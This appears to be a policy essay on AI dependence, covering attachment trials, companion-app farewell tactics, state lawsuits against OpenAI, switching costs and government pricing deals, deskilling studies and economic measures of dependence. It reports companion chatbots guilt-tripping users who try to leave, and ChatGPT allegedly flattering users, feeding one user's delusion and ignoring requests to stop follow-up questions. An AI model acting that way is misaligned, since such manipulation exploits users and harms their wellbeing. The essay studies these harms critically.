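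The best evidence on affection comes from randomized trials. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, a paper from late 2025, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking. Their trials had 3,532 participants, and the longest exposure lasted four weeks. People enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions at first, but their enjoyment declined over the weeks even as they showed growing signs of attachment and became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Addiction researchers distinguish "liking" something from "wanting" it, and in drug addiction the wanting can outlast the liking. The trials found an early and mild version of that split. A month of use brought no detectable benefit to participants' emotional or social health.

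Effects were strongest for moderately affectionate models and weaker for the most effusive ones. So a company that tested several personalities and kept the one users preferred could end up with the one they become most attached to, even if it never measured attachment.

Despite these results, companionship from a chatbot can have value. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues found in earlier experiments that talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person, at least in the short term. Someone who is frightened in the middle of the night may also have nobody else to talk to.

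### Prompts to stay and notifications

ChatGPT often ends an answer by offering to do something more. The offer can be useful, since a person who asked for a recipe may want a shopping list, but it also removes a natural stopping point in the conversation. In one private suit, described in NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*, a woman alleges that she repeatedly asked ChatGPT to stop adding follow-up questions and that it kept going back to them. This could be the result of a design to prolong use, or the model may just be bad at following standing instructions.

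Companion apps, which sell conversation with an artificial friend or partner, have gone further. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a 2025 working paper, De Freitas and colleagues collected 1,200 farewells from users of six popular apps. The companions answered more than a third of them with some kind of emotional pressure. A companion might say that the user was leaving too soon, hint at something the user would miss, make the user feel guilty, or write as if it were physically holding the user back. One of the six apps, designed for mental wellness, used none of these tactics, so a companion app can work without them.

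The team then had about 3,300 American adults chat with a companion that answered their goodbye with either a neutral farewell or a manipulative one. The manipulative replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times, though from a low base, since most people who say goodbye stop soon afterwards. Participants stayed mainly because they were curious or annoyed, not because they were enjoying themselves. People who noticed the manipulation were also more inclined to abandon the app, especially when the companion sounded needy or coercive. A company that looked only at minutes per session would see the gain immediately, but the loss of customers would not show up until months later.

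Notifications can bring people back to an app after they have closed it. Social media apps can send one whenever another person posts or reacts, and users keep checking partly because they cannot tell in advance whether it will be worth opening. Chatbots, by contrast, have traditionally waited for the user to write first, but providers are now building assistants that act unprompted. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI introduced Pulse, which prepares a morning briefing from a user's past chats. Pulse offers a limited set of items rather than an endless feed, but it does give people a reason to open the app every day.

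### Subscriptions and advertising

How a provider earns money affects which of these habits it has reason to encourage. With a flat monthly subscription, each extra message uses computing power but brings in no extra money, so the most profitable subscriber rarely writes and never cancels. The provider therefore gains little from long sessions but does gain from being hard to replace, for instance by remembering past conversations. A provider that sells advertising has reason to encourage long sessions, because more time in the app means more advertisements.

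OpenAI now earns money from both subscriptions and advertising, which it began testing in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026. It said at the time that it does not optimise ChatGPT for time spent. Florida alleges that long conversations are still valuable to the company because they supply training data and lead users to buy more expensive subscriptions. The state's main example is Allan Brooks, who came to believe over several weeks that he and ChatGPT had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. According to the complaint, ChatGPT told him that he would need a paid subscription to develop the theory further, and he bought one immediately. The advice may have been accurate, since free accounts had tighter limits, but OpenAI earned money from his delusion whether or not anyone there intended it.

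### Heavy use, loneliness and compulsion

Those experiments tested single features. In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a broader trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues. The researchers randomly assigned 981 adults to nine groups and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The groups differed in whether people used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and in whether they talked about personal matters, impersonal tasks or anything they liked.

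The conversation modes and topics assigned to participants had fairly modest effects. Voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence a little compared with text, but the advantage faded among heavy users. People who had personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier, but less emotionally dependent, than people who could talk about anything. The clearest pattern was that participants who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, spent less time with other people, and reported more emotional dependence and problematic use.

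Florida cites this last result to support its case, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to long or short use. A divorce, for example, might lead someone to chat more and also make them lonelier. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one made people lonelier overall. Still, OpenAI helped run and publish the research, whereas Philip Morris stopped its scientists from publishing the rat experiments on nicotine.

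OpenAI also analysed millions of ChatGPT conversations for the same project and found that emotional use was rare and that much of it came from a small group of users. An average over all users would therefore hide most of the problem, as it would with alcohol.

The most direct 2026 evidence about teenagers comes from Drexel University. Mohammad Namvarpour and colleagues, in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, analysed 318 posts by people who gave their age as 13 to 17. The posts included descriptions of all six signs that psychologists associate with behavioural addiction:

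- the activity dominates the person's thoughts;
- it changes their mood;
- they need more of it over time;
- they feel bad without it;
- it causes conflict with other people or with schoolwork;
- they go back to it after trying to stop.

Many had started for entertainment or emotional support, and some described lost sleep, trouble at school and strained relationships.

The posts came from a forum about Character.AI, a companion app, but Florida's complaint presents the findings as evidence about "AI chatbots like ChatGPT". People who post about being unable to stop are also unusual users, so the study is good evidence that some teenagers have this experience but does not show how many. Florida also cites a Common Sense Media survey in which 72 per cent of teenagers had used AI for companionship, but that figure includes anyone who had tried it once, so it does not show how many are unable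 to stop. Researchers disagree about whether "AI addiction" is a sound category.

Dependence can also come from lost skill. Florida cites another MIT experiment, in which 83 per cent of the people who wrote essays with ChatGPT could not recall a passage they had just produced. That shows they paid little attention to the essay. Someone who hired a ghostwriter would recall no more, so a longer study is needed to find out whether people lose the ability to write.

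### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight coordinated suits that share lawyers and long identical passages. These eight states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. They give examples of ChatGPT encouraging suicide, assisting violence and offering dangerous medical advice.

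Dependence is a smaller part of the argument. The eight states cite flattery and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida goes further, alleging that children have become "addicted" to a tool that feigns compassion. It asks the court to treat features that promote compulsive and prolonged use as an unfair trade practice.

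The evidence behind these allegations is much thinner than the evidence against the tobacco companies. Florida quotes several internal OpenAI documents, including the diary of its president, Greg Brockman, memos by its former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and an e-mail in which a departing safety researcher complained that the company put "product and revenue above all else". These documents reached the public through journalists and an earlier trial. They concern money, honesty and safety testing, and none discusses how hard users find it to stop. On dependence, Florida relies on academic studies, press reports and other people's lawsuits. Bernard and Hendrix mention whistleblowers and OpenAI's own public admissions as support for the eight newer suits, but they describe no internal document about dependence.

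The case against tobacco companies was strong because they studied addiction, designed for it and then denied it. The public record on OpenAI does not show the same sequence. OpenAI studied emotional dependence and published the results, and after releasing an update that made ChatGPT more flattering, it withdrew the update and explained why. Internal documents could change this assessment, and the states have begun asking for them. In June 2026 New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about its advertising, its treatment of minors, the model's tendency to flatter, and how the company encourages people to keep using the service, according to Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*. The most useful documents would be the results of OpenAI's comparisons between versions of ChatGPT and the messages in which staff decided which version to release.

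Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* noted that OpenAI has denied wrongdoing in earlier lawsuits of this kind. In reply to the eight states, the company said that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many rival products lack, that no system can be perfect, and that it wanted to work with states on industry-wide rules (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). In that statement, OpenAI discussed safety in general and did not address the claim that it builds dependence on purpose.

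### Safeguards and how well they work

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. ChatGPT also reminds users to take breaks during long sessions, which California now requires of companion chatbots when the user is a minor. Florida objects that the parental controls apply only if the family chooses to link the teenager's account to a parent's. A teenager hiding heavy use has little reason to agree to that.

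Public evidence that these measures reduce dependence is scarce. The most detailed figures come from OpenAI, which reported in October 2025 that it had trained ChatGPT to encourage contact with other people when a user seemed to be relying on it too heavily. In deliberately difficult test conversations, the new model behaved as the company wanted 97 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the previous version. OpenAI also estimated that about 0.15 per cent of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That was about 1.2 million of its roughly 800 million weekly users at the time.

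ChatGPT improved a lot on the test, but OpenAI wrote both the standard and the test, which scored ChatGPT's replies and didn't track what users did next. A gentle suggestion to call a friend might work, or users might ignore it as smokers ignored the early warnings on cigarette packs. OpenAI could find out by giving the reminders to a random half of its heavy users and checking a few months later which half slept better, saw more of other people and found it easier to put the phone down.

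## How AI providers become hard to replace at work

An office can depend on an AI system even if nobody feels attached to it. Staff connect the system to the company's records, learn its quirks and stop doing some tasks by hand. After a few years, replacing it would take a lot of time and money. The closest public record of a company discussing this kind of dependence is about Microsoft, whose Windows software ran most personal computers in the 1990s.

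### Microsoft's memo on switching costs

On 21 February 1997 Aaron Contorer, a Microsoft manager, drafted a memo for Bill Gates about why customers stayed with Windows. The European Commission (2004), which enforces competition law in the European Union, quoted it in a decision against the company. Contorer wrote that other companies had built Windows so deeply into their programs that "there is a huge switching cost to using a different operating system instead". He said customers had put up with faulty drivers, high running costs and other mistakes because of this switching cost, and that without it "we would have been dead a long time ago".

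Windows was hard to switch away from because programs relied on its API, the set of commands a program uses to make the operating system open a file or draw a window. A program written with those commands will not run on another system unless someone rewrites it. Developers therefore wrote for the system with the most users, and users bought the system with the most programs. Gates testified in 2002 that Microsoft had called this the "positive feedback loop".

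Well-funded rivals failed to break the loop. Sun Microsystems spent years trying to copy an early version of the commands and gave up. IBM spent tens of millions of dollars attracting developers to its own system, OS/2 Warp, and imitating part of the Windows API, but the system never won more than 10 per cent of the market. IBM had to sell its own PCs with Windows on them. PC makers could install Linux for almost nothing, and by the end of the 1990s it was about as easy to use, yet Microsoft hardly changed its prices. In the year to June 2003, it kept about 81 per cent of its revenue from Windows for PCs as operating profit.

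Microsoft replied that a true monopolist would have charged ten or twenty times as much for Windows, and that new devices such as handheld computers could displace the PC. The Commission answered that a company can be dominant now even if it may later lose that position. Smartphones did later replace Windows for a great deal of computing, so Microsoft was partly right about the long run.

As with the tobacco papers, an opponent chose this memo, which the Commission received from Sun, a competitor. Despite high switching costs, the Commission ordered Microsoft to share technical information with rivals and to offer a version of Windows without its media player. Customers' computers kept working. Microsoft objected that the decision would weaken dominant companies' incentives to innovate, eWeek reported. An order to stop using Windows would have met far more resistance, because customers would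 have had to face the switching costs that Contorer described.

### How switching costs shape prices

Economists use a two-period model to explain why sellers may lose money on new customers. In the model, any seller pays c to serve a customer for one period, a customer who switches sellers loses s, and a dollar in the second period is worth d dollars today. Sellers in the model cannot make binding promises about later prices.

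The model is easiest to solve backwards from the second period. A rival then cannot afford to charge less than c, so switching would cost the customer at least c + s. Her current seller can keep her by charging just under c + s, for a profit of about s. In the first period, that later profit is worth ds, and sellers compete for it by cutting their opening price to c − ds.

With c = 20, s = 15 and d = 0.9, the opening price is 20 − 0.9 × 15 = 6.50 and the later price is 20 + 15 = 35. The seller first loses 13.50 and then earns 15, which is worth 13.50 at the start. Valued at the start, the customer's payments total 6.50 + 0.9 × 35 = 38, the same as if she had paid 20 each time. A price below cost therefore doesn't prove that the seller is cheating her.

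Real customers may do worse, because sellers can spend their expected profit on advertising instead of discounts. People also tend to use too much of a product when its price is 6.50 and too little when it is 35. A seller can also let quality slip instead of raising the price, and Contorer's memo describes customers who put up with this.

The model also helps explain when customers would defend a provider against the government. If several other providers remain, a customer who already pays 35 loses nothing when the government removes hers, because moving also costs her 35. If she pays only 25, a forced move costs her an extra 10, so she has a reason to object. A provider that wanted its customers as allies would therefore charge less than lock-in allows.

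This analysis covers only switching from one seller to another. If a government restricted every seller at once, the buyer would lose whatever the product was worth to her beyond its price, which could be much more than s. Dependence on one provider is a separate problem from dependence on AI in general, and a policy that reduces one may not reduce the other.

### Below-cost offers to agencies, universities and students

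In August 2025 three AI providers offered their systems to US federal agencies for a dollar or less. The buyer was the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the whole federal government. Token Runner's *A Dollar a Year* (2026) gives the original prices, and FedScoop, a news site on government technology, reported what followed. Providers now charge mostly by the token, a short piece of text.

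| Provider | First price | Later terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency, until 30 September 2026 | Half price on tokens until the end of 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1, until 31 October 2026 | 40 per cent off tokens |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | Same price, extended twice, until 28 February 2027 |

A dollar cannot cover the cost of serving a whole agency for a year. By the time OpenAI raised its price, it counted more than a million government employees with access to ChatGPT, according to Will (2026), in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, wrote that agencies were contending with "dependency on promotional pricing". The model predicts this pattern of a very low price followed by a higher one.

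Other details fit it less well. OpenAI waived a monthly fee of $15 per user and set no minimum order, so an agency can stop buying whenever it likes. Google kept its price at 47 cents (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). The three companies are still competing for the same agencies, and the later prices are still well below what ordinary customers pay.

The size of the subsidy is uncertain. GSA puts its savings from AI tools at $1.4 billion for about 3.5 million federal employees, or roughly $400 each. But it measured the savings against list prices, which few agencies would have paid for so many people, and nobody has audited the figure.

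The new contracts only partly limit later price rises. OpenAI promised half off through 2028, but it sets the list price itself. Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026) also lists "most-favored pricing protections". Such clauses usually stop a seller from giving similar customers a better deal, so agencies that would struggle to leave gain some protection when similar customers could leave easily. The analyst firm Gartner warned that buyers find usage-based bills hard to predict because providers do not explain clearly how they count tokens.

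AI providers have made similar offers to universities and students. In spring 2025 OpenAI gave American and Canadian college students its $20-a-month plan free through the exam season, and Google offered students a free year of its paid plan. California State University agreed to pay OpenAI about $17 million over 18 months to cover more than half a million students and staff, or less than $2 a month each. That price could still cover OpenAI's costs, since many of them will hardly use it. In the model, students are attractive customers because most have no provider yet and will soon take their habits to an employer.

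There are innocent explanations for all of these offers. People can't judge a new kind of tool until they have tried it, and companies also give away samples of products that don't lock customers in, such as cheese. AI gets cheaper to run, so a fixed price that loses money in the first months may break even later. A provider may simply want the prestige of government customers or the goodwill of officials.

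Prices over the next few years should help distinguish these explanations. If providers are exploiting lock-in, the customers who would find it hardest to switch will pay the most. If the offers were samples, old and new customers will eventually pay the same ordinary price. If costs are falling fast, prices will stay low for everyone. Providers' internal forecasts of renewal prices would answer the question sooner.

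### Integration and stored data

A company that adopts an AI system usually connects it to e-mail, customer files or program code. Staff then write instructions for it, test them and learn where it tends to go wrong. Some of this work is useful only with that provider.

Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 software developers at Microsoft about what AI had made possible for them. Developers described writing down knowledge they had carried in their heads so that AI systems could use it as background and standards. How far this ties a company to one provider depends on where the notes are stored. A company can quickly move a text file on its own computers to a rival provider, but it may not be able to move a history stored in one provider's memory feature.

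In government, security approval also makes providers harder to replace. The GSA deals with OpenAI and Google cover versions that have passed FedRAMP, the federal security review for cloud services. Agencies may be unable to use a cheaper rival without that approval. OpenAI's deal also includes training and deployment guidance. Agencies need this help, but if they switch providers, their staff will have to relearn anything specific to OpenAI's products.

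These are reasons to expect switching costs, but they don't establish how large the costs are. To measure them, outsiders would need invoices and records of staff hours from organisations that have switched AI providers, and few have published any.

### Loss of skill

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken professional skill comes from four Polish clinics that introduced a tool in late 2021 to mark possible growths during colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors did without the tool in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent. All 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience cannot explain the fall.

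Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, gives several reasons to be cautious about the study. The two groups of patients differed, and the researchers could adjust for only some of the differences. The researchers also did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. Detection of the more advanced growths did not change. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over an average of 28 years, so the doctors may have kept their skill but been less attentive.

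A Norwegian trial then tested the question more directly and found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of an AI tool. The figures below show how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

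| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that neither group was significantly better or worse after AI than before it. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before it (95 per cent range 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside that range, though the two studies counted slightly different things. The Norwegian result is less certain for the less experienced doctors, because three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

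So the medical evidence for lost skill is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study. The tools seem useful on the whole. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors using AI found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of patients, compared with 36.7 per cent for doctors without it. If the decline in the Polish study is real, a clinic that keeps its tool may never notice the loss, which will matter only when the tool is unavailable.

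The risk for programmers is slightly different, because they may never learn a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, according to a summary by Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work. The gap was widest on debugging, which people need when they check an AI system's code or take over from it. The assistant did not make people significantly faster on average.

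Results depended heavily on how the developers used the assistant. Those who handed over the whole task finished in 19.5 minutes and scored 39 per cent. Those who had the assistant write the code and then worked to understand it took 24 minutes and scored 86 per cent. These groups were tiny, and the developers chose their own approach, so the second group may have learned more because they were more curious. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, which was already old when the paper came out.

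Other studies of learning disagree with one another:

- In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with access to AI did better on later tests without it. Their advantage was about a quarter of what a study session normally adds, and some of it remained a week later.
- In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once the help had gone. They may have been weaker at puzzles to begin with. Making the help cheaper led people to use it more often, which is relevant to free offers for students.
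- *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use went with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those who had reached elite contests.

AI seems to help people who practise with it, but to hold back those who use it to avoid practising. An employer who cares only about this week's output may not be able to tell which way a worker is using it.

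### Loss of staff and fallback procedures

An organisation can lose the ability to work without AI even if every employee keeps their skills. An insurer might, for example, go from 40 clerks processing claims by hand to 10 using AI. Those 10 may all remember the old method, but without the system they would fall behind within days, and hiring 30 more could take months.

Some work has only ever been done with AI. In Choudhuri's survey, 36.9 per cent of the developers described taking on work that had been beyond their reach before AI. If their employer lost access, it would have no earlier way of doing that work to return to. The ability to take on such work is also a large benefit, and may be the main reason companies buy these systems. The figure is based on self-reports from developers at a company that sells AI tools for programmers.

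A slow loss of this kind could escape notice. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that data on how people use AI at work mostly show them applying skills they already have, and reveal little about whether beginners are gaining new ones. It also argues that controlled experiments are too small to show whether AI is eroding skill on a large scale, and it does not conclude that this is happening. A firm could look productive for years while its experienced staff retired and nobody learned to replace them.

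### Unwillingness to work without AI

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, encountered this problem by accident (METR, 2026). In early 2025, it randomly assigned experienced programmers to do some tasks with AI and others without. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. When METR began a similar experiment that August, more programmers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI.

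Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers who joined METR's study said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks on which METR had barred AI. Another avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. A third developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

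The new study had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks now took an estimated 18 per cent less time for the ten developers who had also been in the first study and 4 per cent less for newcomers, though both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. METR thinks the real gain was probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most from AI were missing from the data.

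Most of this reluctance probably comes from not wanting to spend 20 hours on a job that takes two with AI, rather than from anything like withdrawal. METR had also cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50, which must have put some developers off, though its interviews suggested that higher expectations of AI mattered more. Still, developers were already giving up paid work to avoid being without a tool that, in METR's measurements only months earlier, had made people like them slower. An employer or government that wanted them to stop using it would meet the same reluctance, whether or not the developers were right about the benefit.

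### What weakens lock-in

Changing AI provider is in some ways much easier than leaving Windows was. According to Sun, a rival operating system had to reproduce more than 2,500 interfaces before customers' programs would run. An AI model takes instructions in ordinary language, so most of what a company writes for one model will more or less work with another. The ways models connect to files and other software are also becoming more alike. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for these connections, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year. A careful company still has to repeat its tests after switching, because models make different mistakes.

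Downloadable models give buyers another way to avoid depending on a provider, because a company that keeps a copy on computers it controls can go on using it if the developer raises its prices or shuts down. But having a free alternative may not be enough. Linux was free, yet it won few office users while their programs still needed Windows. Downloadable models also make restriction harder in one way, because a government can't easily recall copies that thousands of companies already hold.

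Buyers can protect themselves by using several providers and independently measuring results. GSA has deals with three competing companies. Zhou's hospital unit tried an AI colonoscopy tool for three months and did not continue with it. The unit found adenomas in 40.1 per cent of patients with the tool and 41.8 per cent without it. It already tracked each doctor's results, so it could see that it would lose nothing by stopping.

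Figures on how often companies change provider are scarce, and the most useful ones are about a year old. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, reported in July 2025 that 11 per cent of the businesses it surveyed had switched provider in the previous year, and another 66 per cent had moved to a newer model from the same provider. In December 2025 it estimated that Anthropic received 40 per cent of business spending on access to models, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent. US merger authorities measure concentration by adding up the squares of the market shares. They call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, and these three shares alone give 2,770.

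The same estimates put OpenAI at 50 per cent and Anthropic at 12 per cent two years earlier. A market leader could hardly fall that fast if its customers were as stuck as Windows users were. Few businesses left their provider in a given year, but total spending was growing so quickly that new customers, and old ones adding a second provider, could change the ranking. Once growth slows, providers will depend more on existing customers, and switching costs will matter more.

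Competition of this kind makes it easier for a government to remove a single AI supplier, as has already happened in the United States. European rules that help customers switch cloud providers also make this easier. But competition does little to make it easier to limit all AI providers. An office that can move from ChatGPT to Claude in a week may still be unable to do its work without one or the other, and easy switching may have made its managers more comfortable with becoming that dependent.

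## Telling dependence from usefulness

The programmers who turned down METR's paid work rather than do half of it without AI may be dependent on the tool, or they may just find it very useful. In both cases they would use it heavily and object to losing it. People also use their refrigerators every day and would protest a ban, simply because refrigerators are useful. A regulator therefore cannot distinguish dependence from usefulness by looking at heavy use and customer anger.

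Economists who study addiction divide it into habit formation and self-control problems. Habit formation means that using a product today makes a person want it more tomorrow. A self-control problem means that she uses it more than she would have chosen beforehand. Habit formation alone can be harmless, since a person who practises the piano also comes to want to play more. The habit does damage when combined with poor self-control, because each unplanned hour of use strengthens the later urge.

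Researchers have tried to separate dependence from usefulness in three ways. They compare what people do with what they planned to do, ask what people would pay for everyone to stop using the product, or take the product away and see what happens.

### Planned use and actual use

Suppose a person spends x minutes a day on an app and would have chosen x* minutes in advance. The unwanted share of her use is (x − x*)/x. If x is 100 and x* is 70, the unwanted share is 30 per cent, and she endorses the other 70 minutes, even if others think them excessive. x* is hard to measure because people can say anything when asked how they would ideally spend their time.

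*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports an experiment with about 2,000 American adults. Participants installed an Android app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also use the app to set daily limits. These took effect the next day, so participants chose them before they were tempted, and most could not override them on the spot. Although nobody paid them to set limits, 78 per cent set ones that restricted their use and kept them into the final weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks, which suggests they expected to exceed their planned use without them.

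The researchers tested for habit separately by paying a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day during the payments, and was still 19 minutes a day lower in the next three weeks and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. This lasting drop suggests habit, because people responding only to the money would have returned to their old use as soon as the payments ended.

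The 22 minutes probably underestimate unwanted use, because they leave out how habits build up over years. When the researchers put both results into a model of habit, they estimated that participants would use the apps 48 minutes less a day, or 31 per cent less, if they had no self-control problems. In the formula, x is about 155 minutes and x* is about 107.

People vary widely around that average. In a later policy brief, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that unwanted use was under 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and over 100 minutes for 13 per cent. The participants were volunteers, the experiment took place early in the pandemic, and the 31 per cent estimate depends on the model's assumptions, such as a straight-line demand curve. The researchers also guided people through setting their limits, which probably made the limits more effective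 than an option in a settings menu would be.

According to the brief, unwanted use cost participants about $4.62 each over three weeks, or roughly $20 billion a year across all American users. Other estimates of the value a single platform gives its American users range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year. A product can therefore be addictive for many of its users and still leave them better off overall.

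Researchers on AI dependence have mostly used questionnaires instead. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use. Almost all relied on surveys, which do not give an unwanted share to compare with the 31 per cent. An AI version of the experiment would also need a different unit. A student can hand over a whole essay in two minutes, so x should probably be the number of assignments she gives to a chatbot, and x* the number she would have chosen at the start of term. The method would be even harder to apply at work, where the employer often decides how much AI people use.

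### What people would pay for everyone to stop

A person can stick to her plans for using a product and still wish it did not exist, if she uses it only because everyone around her does. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, call this a product market trap. They tested for it by asking more than 1,000 American college students to state the price at which they would give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The researchers told the students that a randomly drawn offer might later become real, so misstating their price could leave them worse off.

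| Who stops for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The user alone | Users want $55 | Users want $47 |
| The user, while the researchers also ask other students to stop | Users want $39 | Users want $37 |
| All participating students at the university | Users would pay $24 | Users would pay $6 |
| All participating students, with non-users' answers included | Students would pay $43 | Students would pay $9 |

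The average TikTok user wanted $55 to quit alone but would have paid $24 for the whole group to quit. People who kept using a platform they wished did not exist most often said they did so for fear of missing out. Only 5 per cent of students said they would prefer a world without Maps, so the students did not simply dislike apps.

Measured in dollars, the result is much stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. About 60 per cent of TikTok's users put a negative value on having it on campus for those four weeks, compared with 46 per cent of Instagram's. But when the researchers asked whether people would prefer a world without the platform, 57 per cent of Instagram users said yes, compared with only 33 per cent of TikTok users. Perhaps a month off TikTok with their friends appeals to users more than losing the app for good. Students on a campus may feel more social pressure than most adults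 do.

Still, many TikTok users would apparently have welcomed a restriction that covered all their friends, though a regulator who knew only the $55 would expect them to fight any restriction.

The closest study of AI is *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025), which concerns schoolwork and reports experiments with about 2,000 parents of teenagers. In the main experiment, American parents stated the most they would pay for a three-month AI subscription worth $60 for their child if 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of other teenagers in their state used AI. The amount rose by more than 60 per cent, or about $11, from the lowest share to the highest.

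The researchers also told a random half of these parents about a trial in which students who had used AI did worse when they later worked without it. This made parents more pessimistic about AI, and 57 per cent of them said they would prefer a world where no student could use it, compared with 44 per cent of the other parents. But it hardly changed how much they would pay for their own child to use AI. This is what one would expect if parents thought their child would fall behind by giving up AI while other students kept using it.

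Social pressure explains only part of this. Chicago Booth's *Parents trapped between circuits* reports that among parents who favoured a ban but let their own children use AI, 20 per cent mentioned a fear of falling behind, while more than 70 per cent said AI would help their children in the short run. The parents answered a yes-or-no question about a ban, so the study gives no dollar figure for AI to compare with TikTok's $24. Schoolwork may also be a special case because teachers grade students against one another, whereas an adult who asks a chatbot about a rash gains nothing if her neighbour loses access.

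### The price of a month without AI

There are good estimates of how much money users would want to give up AI while others keep using it. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would go without all AI tools for a month for a sum between $1 and $500. Each person saw one randomly chosen sum, and the researchers fitted a curve to the share who accepted each sum.

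| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median user | about $3.40 | about $11.40 |
| Average | $98 | $124.50 |

Half of users would have given up every chatbot for a month for about the price of lunch. The average is about eleven times higher because a minority value AI very highly, and 12 per cent refused even $500. The true average is probably higher still, since the researchers capped valuations at $500. In an update, *What is generative AI worth?*, Nguyen reports that individual valuations fell slightly between March and July 2026, but growth in the number of users raised the total value to $183 billion a year.

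These answers were hypothetical, and we can't tell from them why a person would want a lot of money to give up AI. She might refuse $500 because she earns her living with AI, because she can no longer write a report without it, or because she would miss an AI companion. In a study of young adults in Bogotá, cited in *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?*, AI tools were more rewarding than money under some conditions. That doesn't establish dependence either, because people also forgo money for things that are useful.

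The TikTok results show another limit of the survey. Each person imagined giving up AI while everyone else kept it. If part of AI's value lies in keeping up with classmates or colleagues, that part would disappear if everyone stopped using it, and the $183 billion total would overstate society's loss.

The low median suggests that most users were not badly dependent on AI in early 2026, at least in their private lives and over a month. The survey did not cover offices, and an office that had rebuilt its work around AI could answer very differently.

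### Taking the product away

When people lose a product, researchers can track their distress, their performance and how long they take to recover. A drop in performance can reflect the product's usefulness as well as dependence, because anyone who loses a good tool gets slower. Let A be a worker's output with AI, B her output after losing it, and N what her output would have been if she had never used it. Then A − N measures usefulness and N − B measures lost skill.

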